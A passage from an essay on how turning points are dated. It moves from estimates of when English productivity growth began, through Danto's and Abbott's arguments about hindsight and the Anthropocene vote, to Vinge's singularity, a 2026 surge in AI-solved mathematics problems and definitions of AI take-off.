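where w, a and l are the logarithms of wages, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The number α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down.

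Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348 as a natural experiment to estimate α, which they put at 0.70. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. With this value, if the population falls by a third, wages should rise by about 33% with no change in productivity. Any rise beyond that counts as productivity growth.

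By 1630, England's wages and population had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people should have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which the old relationship between them could not explain.

The model allows productivity growth to change twice. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one break at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and used the data to estimate which decade between 1550 and 1800 contained the other. Their method gives a probability for each decade rather than a single best date. The probability peaks in 1600, stays high for the next two decades, and then falls.

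They conclude that growth began in 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king and limited the power of the Crown. Some economists credit that revolution with starting growth by making property more secure. But in the basic model the probability of a break before 1680 is 73%, and before the Civil War of the 1640s it is 59%. The method began by treating all 26 decades as equally likely, so these probabilities were 50% and 35% before the data were considered. The data make an early date more likely but do not come close to ruling out a later one. However, the more detailed versions of the model also make 1600 the most likely decade, and none of the estimates shows a leap in growth just after 1688.

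The size of the second break is much less certain than the headline figures suggest. The table gives productivity growth in per cent a decade, with 95% ranges for the preferred model.

| Model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

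The difference between 16% and 5% comes from land. Before steam power, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850 coal supplied about 92% of the energy used in England and Wales. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in production, measured by how much output rises when more land is used, fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860.

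How much productivity growth is needed to explain English wages depends on how strongly population growth pushed them down. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If extra workers had still lowered wages as much as they did at the time of the Black Death, that growth alone would have cut wages by 57%. Wages in fact rose, so productivity would have had to grow very quickly. If land had become less of a bottleneck, population growth would have lowered wages less, and a smaller rise in productivity would be enough.

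Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the escape from land could also count as productivity growth. The Industrial Revolution is a huge kink if it is counted and a modest one if it is not. In an essay on a working-paper version, Steinsson puts productivity growth at 3% a decade after 1600 and 4% from 1760 to 1860, and calls the acceleration "minimal". The model cannot date the Industrial Revolution in either case, because Bouscasse and colleagues chose 1810 themselves.

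Productivity growth before 1600 may also not have been zero. Kremer's population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, or 13% over the three centuries. That rate is well within the model's margin of error. There is good evidence that growth became much faster in the seventeenth century, but not that there was none before.

Other series disagree more seriously. Gregory Clark, whose wage data the model uses, estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital. His estimates imply that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to a mistake in Clark's 2010 series that created a false drop between 1540 and 1550, which he corrected in 2016. The rest comes from differences in method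 and in the estimated prices of land, labour and capital. Clark found the large swings in his series hard to explain except as measurement error. Robert Allen's separate estimates for agriculture show productivity rising by 162% between 1500 and 1850, which also casts doubt on Clark's result.

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, in contrast, find slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270. Some of that growth could have occurred without any rise in productivity, since a smaller population has more land per person. But the population had recovered by about 1630, so a lasting rise in output per person by then is hard to reconcile with productivity unchanged since 1300.

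### Which dates conflict

| Date | What changed | Whose date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1600 | Productivity began sustained growth | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| Late 1750s | Patents began to grow faster | Sullivan |
| 1760 | Competition began to replace regulation | Toynbee |
| 1783–1802 | Modern industry took off, led by cotton | Rostow |
| About 1800 | Income per head began to grow much faster | Deane and Cole |
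| About 1830 | Income per head began to grow much faster | Crafts |

Only the last two dates directly contradict each other, because they concern the same quantity in the same country. Better data could show that one is wrong, and most economic historians now side with Crafts. Clark and Bouscasse and colleagues disagree in the same way. Rostow's date conflicts with later evidence if it marks a sharp rise in national investment, but not if it marks the rise of cotton.

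The other dates are compatible. Productivity could begin to grow slowly around 1600, inventors could begin to take out many more patents in the 1750s, and cotton could boom in the 1780s, decades before any of this raised the average income much. Mokyr points out that even fundamental changes in technology usually take a long time to affect national statistics. The start date of the Industrial Revolution can therefore differ by more than two centuries depending on the variable chosen.

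Historians mostly avoid this problem by giving a period instead of a moment. Mokyr writes that economic revolutions "do not have their Bastille Days". The usual period, 1760 to 1830, covers the surge in cotton and iron and the spread of the first factories, and is accurate enough for most purposes. But it ends too soon for anyone interested mainly in living standards, because on Crafts's figures, growth in income per head increased most after 1830.

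## Turning points that only hindsight can date

Historians could date the Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1830 because they knew what followed. An observer in the 1780s with the accounts of every cotton mill could have known how fast the industry was growing, but not that a lasting rise in incomes would follow. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that no amount of information about the present can make up for not knowing what comes later.

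### What nobody could know in 1618

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. In May 1618 the Chronicler would have recorded that Protestant nobles threw two of the emperor's governors out of a window of Prague Castle. But the Chronicler could not have written "The Thirty Years War began today", because that is true only if the war ends thirty years later.

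Danto called this a narrative sentence. Van den Akker (2025) explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* that such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. "Jones planted a prize-winning rose" describes the planting, but nobody can know the sentence is true until the rose wins its prize. Words such as "began" and "gave rise to" often have the same effect.

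Even a correct forecast can be confirmed only in hindsight. Someone in 1618 might have predicted thirty years of war, perhaps for good reasons, but those reasons would have differed from the evidence historians have now, which includes the peace of 1648.

Better measurements would not have helped the Chronicler, and neither would a more exact definition of "war". The only remedy was to wait.

Many claims about a singularity are narrative sentences. If a singularity begins when something starts that will go on to transform the world, then Stripe's claim that it began on 1 January 2026 refers to the future as well as to January. The claim that more firms signed up this January than last January makes no reference to the future. Danto's argument does not apply to a threshold defined entirely by present quantities, so anyone with good enough data can say on the day that the world has crossed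 it.

The philosophical article *What did Danto show?* accepts the argument about 1618 but denies that it reveals anything special about history. Biologists face the same problem when a population splits in two. The split is the origin of a new species only if the groups stay apart for long enough, so a biologist watching it happen can't know whether a new species is beginning.

The article separates these cases from ones in which the facts are already settled but people lack the concept they need. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the scratched rocks and stranded boulders left by a glacier all around them. Darwin recognized the signs only years later. If a transition is like the Welsh valley, today's data may already contain the evidence for it, whereas part of the evidence for a transition like the war does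 not exist yet.

*What did Danto show?* concludes that all this matters little in practice, because everybody knows that an explanation has to wait for the facts. That may be true of working scientists, but people who announce the start of an era often seem unaware that they are making a forecast.

### How long a new course has to last

The sociologist Andrew Abbott came to a similar view by studying how lives and careers change direction. *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (Legewie and Tucci, 2019) reports that most scholars agree with him that a turning point connects two distinct and stable phases. We can therefore identify one only after enough time has passed to show that a new course has begun. Suppose a woman loses her job in March. The loss was an interruption if she has a similar job by June but a turning point if she never works again, even though the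 day she lost the job was the same in both cases.

Abbott also offered a mathematical definition, in which turning points are the maxima and minima of a curve. The peak in world population growth is an example. At the time it was the highest rate so far, and only the later fall made it a peak. Legewie and Tucci object that a maximum or minimum may be part of a cycle. A farmer's income may hit a low every winter without the farmer's life changing direction. They add that a profound change of occupation may not produce either.

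Perfect data would remove the statistical delay in detecting a break in growth, but it would not meet Abbott's requirement. A company that knew for certain that its sales had sped up in January would still not know whether the faster growth would last.

*Turning points* (2008), an essay on the philosophy of social science, argues that people can't know they are at a turning point, because only the larger course of history shows whether a change will persist. This is too strict if knowledge doesn't require certainty. *Swerve, Trope, Peripety* points out that players and fans may sense the moment that will decide a game but can't confirm it until the game is over. Yet when a football team is four goals ahead with a minute left, everyone already knows who will win. People can likewise identify a turning point once a reversal has become very unlikely.

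### Can people notice a transition from within?

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly goes further than Danto or Abbott, claiming that people inside a technological transition cannot perceive it at all and can see the discontinuity only afterwards. He imagines cavemen sitting round a campfire 100,000 years ago, one of whom notices that they are all talking, using words. The others have no idea what he means. Kelly says this scene could never have happened, because people can see a new level of organization only after they have reached it. His friend Esther Dyson compared the experience to waking up, which a dreamer understands afterwards but doesn't see coming.

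Danto's argument does not support this. The people of Prague knew in 1618 that a revolt had started, but they could not know how long the fighting would last.

The campfire story is plausible for two reasons that don't apply to every transition. Language probably developed over many generations, so nobody lived through enough of the change to notice it. And the first speakers had no concept of language, just as Darwin had no concept of a glacial valley.

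The atomic bomb is a clear counterexample. On 6 August 1945, hours after the attack on Hiroshima, President Truman publicly called the new weapon "a harnessing of the basic power of the universe". People could see the discontinuity at once because they knew roughly what ordinary explosives could do and the change took a single day. But only hindsight could show that the bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later was the last nuclear weapon used in war that century.

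The Industrial Revolution lies somewhere in between. The French writers who first called it a revolution noticed it while it was still under way, but decades after it had started.

So Kelly's claim fits changes that take many lifetimes and for which people have no concept. It fits AI less well, because people have discussed a technological singularity since the 1950s and thousands of researchers now measure AI progress month by month. Kelly could reply that the acceleration they notice hides the real change, which he calls "a change in the rules of the game". Nobody can rule that out, but it makes his claim very hard to test, since he could say that any change people notice is not the real one.

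Noticing a change is easier than judging its importance. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested such judgements on almost two million cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. Government historians later chose 1,723 of them for the official record of US foreign policy. The researchers used 22 labels, such as a cable's secrecy and whether it required the president's attention, to estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time. They also trained a computer model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text and the historians' choices, and used it to predict the choices for 1979. The historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables from that year.

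| Method | Cables it marked as historic | Of these, chosen by historians | Chosen cables it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Only about 2% of the cables that diplomats had labelled important at the time made it into the historians' record. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". But the diplomats' labels were still informative, because a random selection of 770 cables would probably have contained at most one of the historians' choices.

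The model did better, and may have done better than the table shows, because 83 of its 173 apparent mistakes concerned the same subjects as cables the historians chose. But it gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as a significant moment in the history of gay rights.

Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". The experiment shows that contemporaries tend to call too many events historic and still miss most of the ones historians later choose, but it can't confirm Danto's argument about what is knowable in principle.

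### A revolution that may not have happened

Later evidence can also show that a supposed turning point was not one. Supporters of the "human revolution" model believed that modern behaviour, such as making art and complex tools, arose suddenly between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, at almost the same time across Africa, Asia and Europe. They thought this change might mark a reorganization of the brain and the origin of language.

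McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that this picture came from paying too much attention to Europe. In Africa, archaeologists had found blades, bone tools, pigments and signs of long-distance trade that were tens of thousands of years older. These finds came from sites far apart in space and time, and McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa had gradually assembled the whole set of behaviours and later carried it to other continents. On this view, the sudden change in Europe was mainly the arrival of people who already had these skills, so an abrupt change in one region's record can reflect migration rather than invention.

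The archaeologist John Shea, who makes stone tools himself, also rejects the division between primitive and modern humans. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't*, he examined tools from a 195,000-year-old site in Ethiopia and found them not very different from what a toolmaker could produce today.

In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, Richard Klein of Stanford University maintains that modern behaviour began with a revolution in East Africa roughly 45,000 years ago. He points to beads from a Kenyan cave that are about 40,000 years old and may be among the first symbols. He agrees with McBrearty and Brooks that modern behaviour began in Africa, but they disagree about when it began and how suddenly.

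They also disagree about how to treat rare early finds. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes a defender of the late date, who wants claims of art from before 50,000 years ago to rest on "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from sealed layers. This rule is a reasonable protection against misdated objects, but if a custom was once uncommon and most of its traces have decayed, it will also exclude genuine early examples and make the change look more sudden than it was. With a looser rule, a few misdated beads could make a sudden change look gradual.

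Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will, who updated McBrearty and Brooks's work, distinguish what people were able to do from what they regularly did. As they discussed on the podcast Many Minds, people have probably had the mental abilities for complex behaviour for the last few hundred thousand years, but used them patchily, partly because of changes in population size. Their work is also evidence against strictly gradual change, since the African record contains long periods with little change. A single worldwide revolution 50,000 years ago is now hard to defend, though complex behaviour may still have become common fairly quickly in some places.

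### The Anthropocene

Geologists recently had to decide whether to date a transition that was still going on. The current geological epoch, the Holocene, began 11,700 years ago after the last glaciation. In 2009 a working group began to consider whether human activity had started a new epoch, the Anthropocene.

The group proposed that it had begun in the early 1950s and eventually settled on 1952. World trade, the use of fossil fuels and nuclear testing all grew enormously around the middle of the century. Geologists normally define a boundary by choosing a point in a particular layer of rock or sediment, known as a golden spike, that they can match with layers elsewhere. Hunt reports in *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth’s history rejected, scientists say* that the group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario in July 2023. Mud settles there in distinct annual layers, and plutonium from hydrogen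 bomb tests provided the main marker.

The proposal went to the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, the panel responsible for the last 2.6 million years. It needed 60% of the vote. Of the 18 members, 4 voted in favour, 12 voted against and 2 abstained, according to the Spanish national research council (CSIC, 2024). The result became public on 5 March 2024.

Opponents accepted that people have transformed the planet, but some thought it was too early to declare an epoch, and many objected that a start in the 1950s left out farming, the clearing of forests and the Industrial Revolution. Supporters answered that a boundary should mark when human influence became visible in sediments around the world at once, not when it first appeared somewhere.

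The losing side also disputed the procedure. In a statement reproduced by Clifford (2024), the subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, and one of its vice-chairs referred to an "alleged" vote. According to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, members of the working group complained that nobody had given them scientific counter-arguments. But on 20 March the International Union of Geological Sciences, whose approval was final, upheld the result. Climate & Capitalism's *IUGS Statement* (2024) reports that no appeal was possible, and that Zalasiewicz was resigning as chair and planned to seek acceptance for the Anthropocene in other ways.

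Some geologists, including Philip Gibbard, who sat on the subcommission, prefer to call the Anthropocene an event. A geological event can be very long and begin at different times in different places. The Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, took many millions of years. An Anthropocene event could include the first farmers as well as the hydrogen bomb. It would have no single start, so it would be of little use to anyone who needs one worldwide date.

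Some of the disagreement arises because the proposal made two claims. The first was that the sediments change in the early 1950s, which the plutonium shows whatever happens next. The second was that this change deserves the rank of an epoch. When the subcommission voted, the proposed epoch was 72 years old, 0.6% of the length of the Holocene so far. Whether the 1950s began something comparable depends partly on the next few thousand years, so to that extent the second claim has the same problem as "The Thirty Years War began today".

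Despite the rejection, a joint statement by the International Union of Geological Sciences and its commission on stratigraphy calls the Anthropocene "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". People can therefore keep using the word without agreeing on when the Anthropocene started.

### What a contemporary can still say

Historians know how things turned out, and they may have concepts that nobody had at the time. But knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines this hindsight bias as the tendency to believe wrongly, after an event, that one had guessed how it would unfold. Historians can also easily forget the many false starts that looked just like the real turning point.

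Hindsight may never give a final answer either. Risi and Sharma note that historians can treat the two world wars as separate conflicts or as parts of a longer one. Historians could not have chosen the second reading in 1930, when the first war seemed to be over. A historian in 2100 may likewise date an AI transition differently from one in 2050, because more will have followed from it by then.

Gill and colleagues recommend that before an archive is opened, historians write down what they expect it to contain, how confident they are, and why. People who think a singularity has begun could do the same with future data. Stripe's founders, for example, could say how many new firms they expect in 2028 if January 2026 was the start, and how many if it was not.

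Danto's argument allows this because it limits what people can know about the future, not how confident they can reasonably be. Suppose one in ten surges of a certain kind lasts, and each of the others has a 30% chance of surviving each year. A new surge then has a 10% chance of being a turning point. If it is still going after a year, that chance rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. After two years it is 55%, and after four it is 93%. The proposed date stays the same while confidence in it grows. Analysts of AI progress likewise dated one speed-up only about a year after it had happened.

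The difficulty is justifying the starting figure of 10%. An observer can estimate such a figure for recessions or wars from past cases, but nobody has a list of past singularities. Someone who started at 1% would be only 55% confident after the same four years.

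## The point after which the past no longer predicts the future

A list of past singularities might not help much if a singularity is essentially the point after which the past is no longer a guide. Vinge held roughly this view, describing it as the point where people must discard their models. On that definition, a singularity happens when forecasts fail, which anyone can check by comparing them with what happened.

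### Why greater minds might be unforeseeable

Vinge came to the idea partly as a novelist. Science-fiction writers had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but by 1993 their careful extrapolations were running into "an opaque wall across the future" that stood much nearer. He thought superhuman intelligence was the cause. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. People will create minds greater than their own.
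2. The choices of those minds will then largely determine what happens.
3. Nobody can foresee the choices of a mind greater than their own.
4. So nobody can foresee what happens once such minds exist.

In 1998 Hanson gathered criticisms of Vinge's essay, and Vinge replied with a milder claim. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, in which prediction fails at a definite point. The milder claim is harder to date because understanding may decline without reaching such a point.

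Premise (3) is almost a truism if it is about single decisions. Anyone who could work out every move that Garry Kasparov would make could play chess as well as he did. But in *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky shows that the outcome can still be predictable. For both Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, he can only guess the best move that he himself can see, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may not know where the friend driving will turn at each junction, but still be sure of reaching the airport.

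If Kasparov chooses among three reasonable moves forty times in a game, he has about 12 quintillion possible sequences, even if his opponent's replies never vary. A forecaster has almost no chance of predicting which one he will play, but nearly all of them may lead to the same result.

Kasparov's skill helps a forecaster predict how a game will end only because the forecaster knows what he wants. If he might prefer to arrange his pieces in a pattern, his skill would not help anyone predict the final position. A superhuman AI's goals are often uncertain. Bostrom argued in the 1998 debate that its builders would be able to choose its values, which would tell us a lot about the outcome, but he allowed that a serious mistake could leave it with different ones. Knowing the goals is also not enough when equally capable minds want opposite things. We know that both players in a world championship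 match want to win, but that doesn't tell us which of them will.

So Yudkowsky's point narrows premise (3) but does not refute it. A greater mind's choices may still be unforeseeable in the ways that matter if its goals are unknown or its rivals are equally capable.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on an email list. Hal Finney took up the common comparison that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to insects, and pointed out that insects predict humans fairly well at the level of detail they need. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived on their "models" of us. Humans might likewise be able to predict some simple things about their successors. This is true but not very reassuring, because simple predictions can miss serious threats, as when a butterfly cannot foresee that someone will plough up its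 meadow.

Hanson objected to the comparison. Goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, he argued, whereas people can, and groups of people already run systems that no single member understands. He thought many futures were possible, as usual, but saw no point beyond which prediction would fail. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, and that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

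In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tried to show what can be foreseen by applying standard economics to a world of "ems", working copies of human brains that run on computers. If an em earns $50,000 a year and the hardware to run another costs $5,000 a year, owners can make $45,000 a year from an extra copy, so they keep copying until competition pushes wages down towards $5,000. This prediction doesn't depend on knowing what ems think, but it does assume competition. A government that rationed copies could keep wages high. Ems are also easier to predict than Vinge's superhuman intelligences because they are human minds, though they may run much faster than ours.

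Premise (2) has exceptions too. Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse in the south of England on 23 September 2090, and no choice that an AI makes is likely to change that. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that people can't foresee the answers to questions that depend on choices by greater minds with unknown or conflicting aims.

This limit on prediction may not be unique to superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow. If Popper was right, the limit has always existed for any question that depends on a future discovery, and faster discovery would bring it closer.

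### The black-hole comparison

A black hole has a singularity at its centre and an event horizon around it. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 newsletter post, explains that the equations of relativity stop making sense at the singularity, much as division by zero does. Vinge wanted his term to suggest a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. His "opaque wall", however, is more like the event horizon, which blocks the view from outside because not even light can get out.

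A black hole that does not spin has a horizon of radius 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and c the speed of light. That is about 3 kilometres for the mass of the Sun. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has about four million times that mass, so its horizon would be some 12 million kilometres from its centre. At that size, gravity differs so little between a person's head and feet that someone falling in would feel nothing special at the horizon. They would reach the singularity about a minute later.

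Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole. In the version The Week quotes, anyone who falls in will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and lose all contact with the rest of the universe forever, though everything will seem the same to them as before.

But Bostrom's traveller can still make predictions after losing the ability to return. Light from outside still reaches someone who has crossed the horizon, so an astronomer who fell in could briefly go on observing the stars. Bostrom's image fits a point of no return, which people might pass while their forecasts still worked. Conversely, nobody may be able to predict a company's share price next month, even though its directors can still undo every decision they have made.

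The comparison also fails because all observers agree on where a black hole's event horizon is, while a prediction horizon is different for each question. (Finding the event horizon exactly would take hindsight, since it depends on which light ever escapes, and so partly on what falls in later.) A prediction horizon is the time beyond which forecasts do no better than ignorance. It is about two weeks for the weather on a particular day and many centuries for eclipses.

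The point at which prediction fails also moves. In the email discussion, Michael Lorrey argued that a singularity is only the horizon of somebody's vision of the future, and that it "will NEVER be reached" because people see further as they become more intelligent. Whether he was right depends on how fast foresight shrinks. A forecaster who could see twenty years ahead in 2000 and lost six months of foresight every year would reach the horizon in 2040.

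| Year | Years of foresight left | Where the horizon lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 2020 |
| 2010 | 15 | 2025 |
| 2020 | 10 | 2030 |
| 2030 | 5 | 2035 |
| 2040 | 0 | 2040 |

The horizon recedes for forty years, as Lorrey expected, but the forecaster reaches it in 2040. If foresight stopped shrinking at five years, the horizon would stay five years away and the forecaster would never reach it. Anyone who wants a date can therefore choose a length of time, such as one year, and ask when forecasts on a particular question stopped being useful that far ahead.

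Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity, but doubted that they would still be the same person. He wrote that it would be odd to say that an embryo that becomes a child has merely extended its horizon. People who did not become superhuman would gain no foresight.

This weakens the fifth claim in the puzzle about dating, that the periods before and after the threshold differ in kind. If the threshold is the point where prediction fails, the difference may lie in the forecasters. Pond weed that grows exponentially grows the same way throughout, but it may still astonish someone who expected linear growth.

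### Historians on the lost future

Reinhart Koselleck, a German historian, thought people had been through something like this before. In *Futures Past* (1979) he distinguished the "space of experience" (what people remember or have learned from earlier generations) from the "horizon of expectation" (what they hope and fear). For most European peasants the two had nearly coincided, because they expected their children to live much as their grandparents had. Educated people could likewise treat history as a teacher, because a ruler can learn from Roman examples if situations recur.

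Koselleck argued that the gap between experience and expectation widened between about 1750 and 1850, a period he called the *Sattelzeit*, or "saddle time". His evidence was the changing meaning of political words in German. "Revolution", for example, had once suggested a return to an earlier state, like the revolution of a planet, and came to mean a break that led to something new.

The period overlaps with the usual dates of the Industrial Revolution, but Koselleck was dating expectations, which can change before incomes do. He also relied heavily on educated writers, whose expectations may have differed from those of farm labourers. Even as philosophers were losing confidence in experience as a guide to the future, it remained useful for some predictions. In 1762, early in the *Sattelzeit*, the Equitable insurance society opened in London and began to set its premiums by age, using tables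 of past deaths.

In Koselleck's account of the modern period, people expected the future to be new but still to grow out of the past, as a later stage of progress or of a nation's development. The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019) that this link has also broken. Since the Second World War, he says, people have come to expect changes that would not continue any earlier development, such as nuclear war, climate catastrophe or machines that surpass humans. He calls this "unprecedented change", and the singularity is one of his main examples.

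Such expectations are probably not new. Medieval Christians expected the end of the world, which was also unlike a continuation of anything they had experienced, and Koselleck himself noted that failed prophecies did little to discredit the belief. People who predict a singularity also draw on the past. Vinge arrived at his dates largely by extending what he called an "amazingly steady curve" in computer hardware. He used a past trend to forecast a point after which past trends would no longer predict the future. This is not a contradiction, but it does mean that the expectation itself rests on experience. Simon's account is more convincing as a description of how people now imagine the future than as evidence about what they can predict.

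### A test of forecasts

A forecaster could measure Vinge's threshold by recording forecast errors. They would choose a quantity and a model, fit the model using only the data up to a certain year, and calculate a range that should contain the next year's value nine times out of ten. They would repeat this for every year and note when the actual value fell outside the range. The threshold is the year when the values first fall outside the range and stay outside it.

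Dating the point after which forecasts stay wrong requires a rule for how long they must stay wrong, because nobody can wait forever. One might require three misses in a row. If the errors were independent, any given three forecasts in a row would all miss by chance one time in a thousand, but a century of yearly forecasts would still have about an 8% chance of containing at least one such run.

The result also depends on the model, even when the data are the same. Suppose a quantity has grown by 2 a year for decades and then starts growing by 10 a year. One forecaster always predicts the same increase as last year, and another predicts the average increase of the last ten years. A forecast counts as a miss if it is off by more than 1. The first forecaster misses once and is then right every time, so by the three-miss rule there was no threshold. The second misses nine years in a row, so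 the rule dates a threshold to the first of those years. After a kink like this, forecasts keep missing until the old trend has little weight in the model, and then the recent past is a good guide again.

Roodman's check on his growth model is a similar case. In 1913, a strict observer could have concluded from the model's run of underestimates that it had permanently failed, but its later errors were overestimates.

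A forecaster can avoid ever missing by giving very wide ranges. "Between 0 and 100" is always a correct forecast of how many of a hundred problems someone will solve, but it is useless. The test therefore also has to compare the model's forecasts with uninformed guesses. Anyone who runs it has to choose the question, the model, how far ahead to forecast, how wide to make the ranges and how many misses count as failure, preferably before seeing the data.

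### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to try this, because solutions to famous problems can be counted and had come slowly for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top hundred had been resolved by mathematicians or AI systems, and when. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

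If fewer than 32 solutions arrived in those 34 years, the average was at most 0.91 a year, or 0.46 in six months. The simplest model assumes that solutions arrive independently at a steady rate, so the probability of exactly k solutions in a period that averages m is e^(−m)mᵏ/k!. With m = 0.46, there is a 63% chance of no solutions in six months, a 29% chance of one, a 7% chance of two and about a 1% chance of three or more. The old record is consistent with this model, which gives about a 38% chance that at least one of the 34 years would have four or more solutions.

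The result of 32 is far above the forecast of zero to two, and changing the model's details would not close the gap. Ranking problems by mentions may favour those that stayed open for a long time, which would make earlier decades look less productive than they were. But this bias cannot explain the whole difference, because matching the new pace would have required mathematicians to solve more than 2,000 problems from a list of 100.

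So forecasts of this quantity failed in the second half of 2026. A more exact date would be harder to defend. On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 papers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), they included results on 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI. The release appears as a jump on a daily chart, but OpenAI chose the day. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that its systems had found the solutions over a period of weeks.

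The count also depends on what qualifies as solved. OpenAI grouped the papers into 372 problems and, according to Leech and colleagues, described 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 solved problems, or about 335 if the special cases are included.

The evidence suggests that AI can do more than find counterexamples, so the wave need not end once it has used up the false conjectures. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

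Few people expected AI to improve at mathematics so quickly. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group, that the best models were at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, calls that assessment obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Litt was only describing the models of the time, but many mathematicians seem to have wrongly assumed that their level would last. By autumn AI had reached a standard that they had not expected for years or even decades, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*.

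Experts were mostly wrong about the timing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Most number theorists had long believed it and had built other theorems on it. They could foresee the answer but not the year, just as Yudkowsky could foresee that Kasparov would win but not which moves he would make. Other results did overturn expert opinion, including the one on the Erdős conjecture and, according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, a slightly faster way of multiplying very large whole numbers.

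A forecaster who had followed AI's test scores instead of the problems it solved might have noticed no threshold. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, noted that gains in mathematics test scores had not sped up much. Steady gains in scores are compatible with a jump in solved problems, because a small gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure on a long task into frequent success. The number of solved problems also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 9% of them, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same number of attempts would have produced about four results.

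It is too early to say whether the errors will stay outside the range, because only one half-yearly forecast has missed by that much. A model refitted to the new pace would soon predict too many solutions, since at most 68 of the hundred problems are still open and solving 32 every six months would exhaust them within about thirteen months. The remaining problems may also be the hardest. Data on OpenAI's failures would help forecasters judge this, but the company has not released data on which of the other 3,600 or so problems its model tried and failed to solve.

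## Gradual and sudden take-off as forecasters define them

Take-off is the shift from the old pace of progress to a much faster one. AI researchers have argued since at least 2008 over whether AI as a whole will surprise people during take-off the way it did in mathematics. Rostow used "take-off" for two decades of British growth, while AI forecasters have applied it to periods ranging from minutes to centuries. Forecasters also disagree about what has to speed up. Two of them can therefore expect the same events and still give different dates.

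### Speed and continuity

A take-off can be fast without any jump or kink, for example if AI capability doubled smoothly every month for ten months. It can also be slow and contain a jump. One breakthrough might double capability overnight, and the next doubling might then take thirty years.

The scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008 was both fast and discontinuous. Paul Christiano agreed that progress would be extremely fast once AI matched humans, but he expected the world to have changed a great deal by then. He saw AI as continuing the accelerating growth of the past, with no jump in level and no kink in the growth rate. Others called this view "slow take-off", which is confusing because Christiano was forecasting faster growth than anyone has ever seen.

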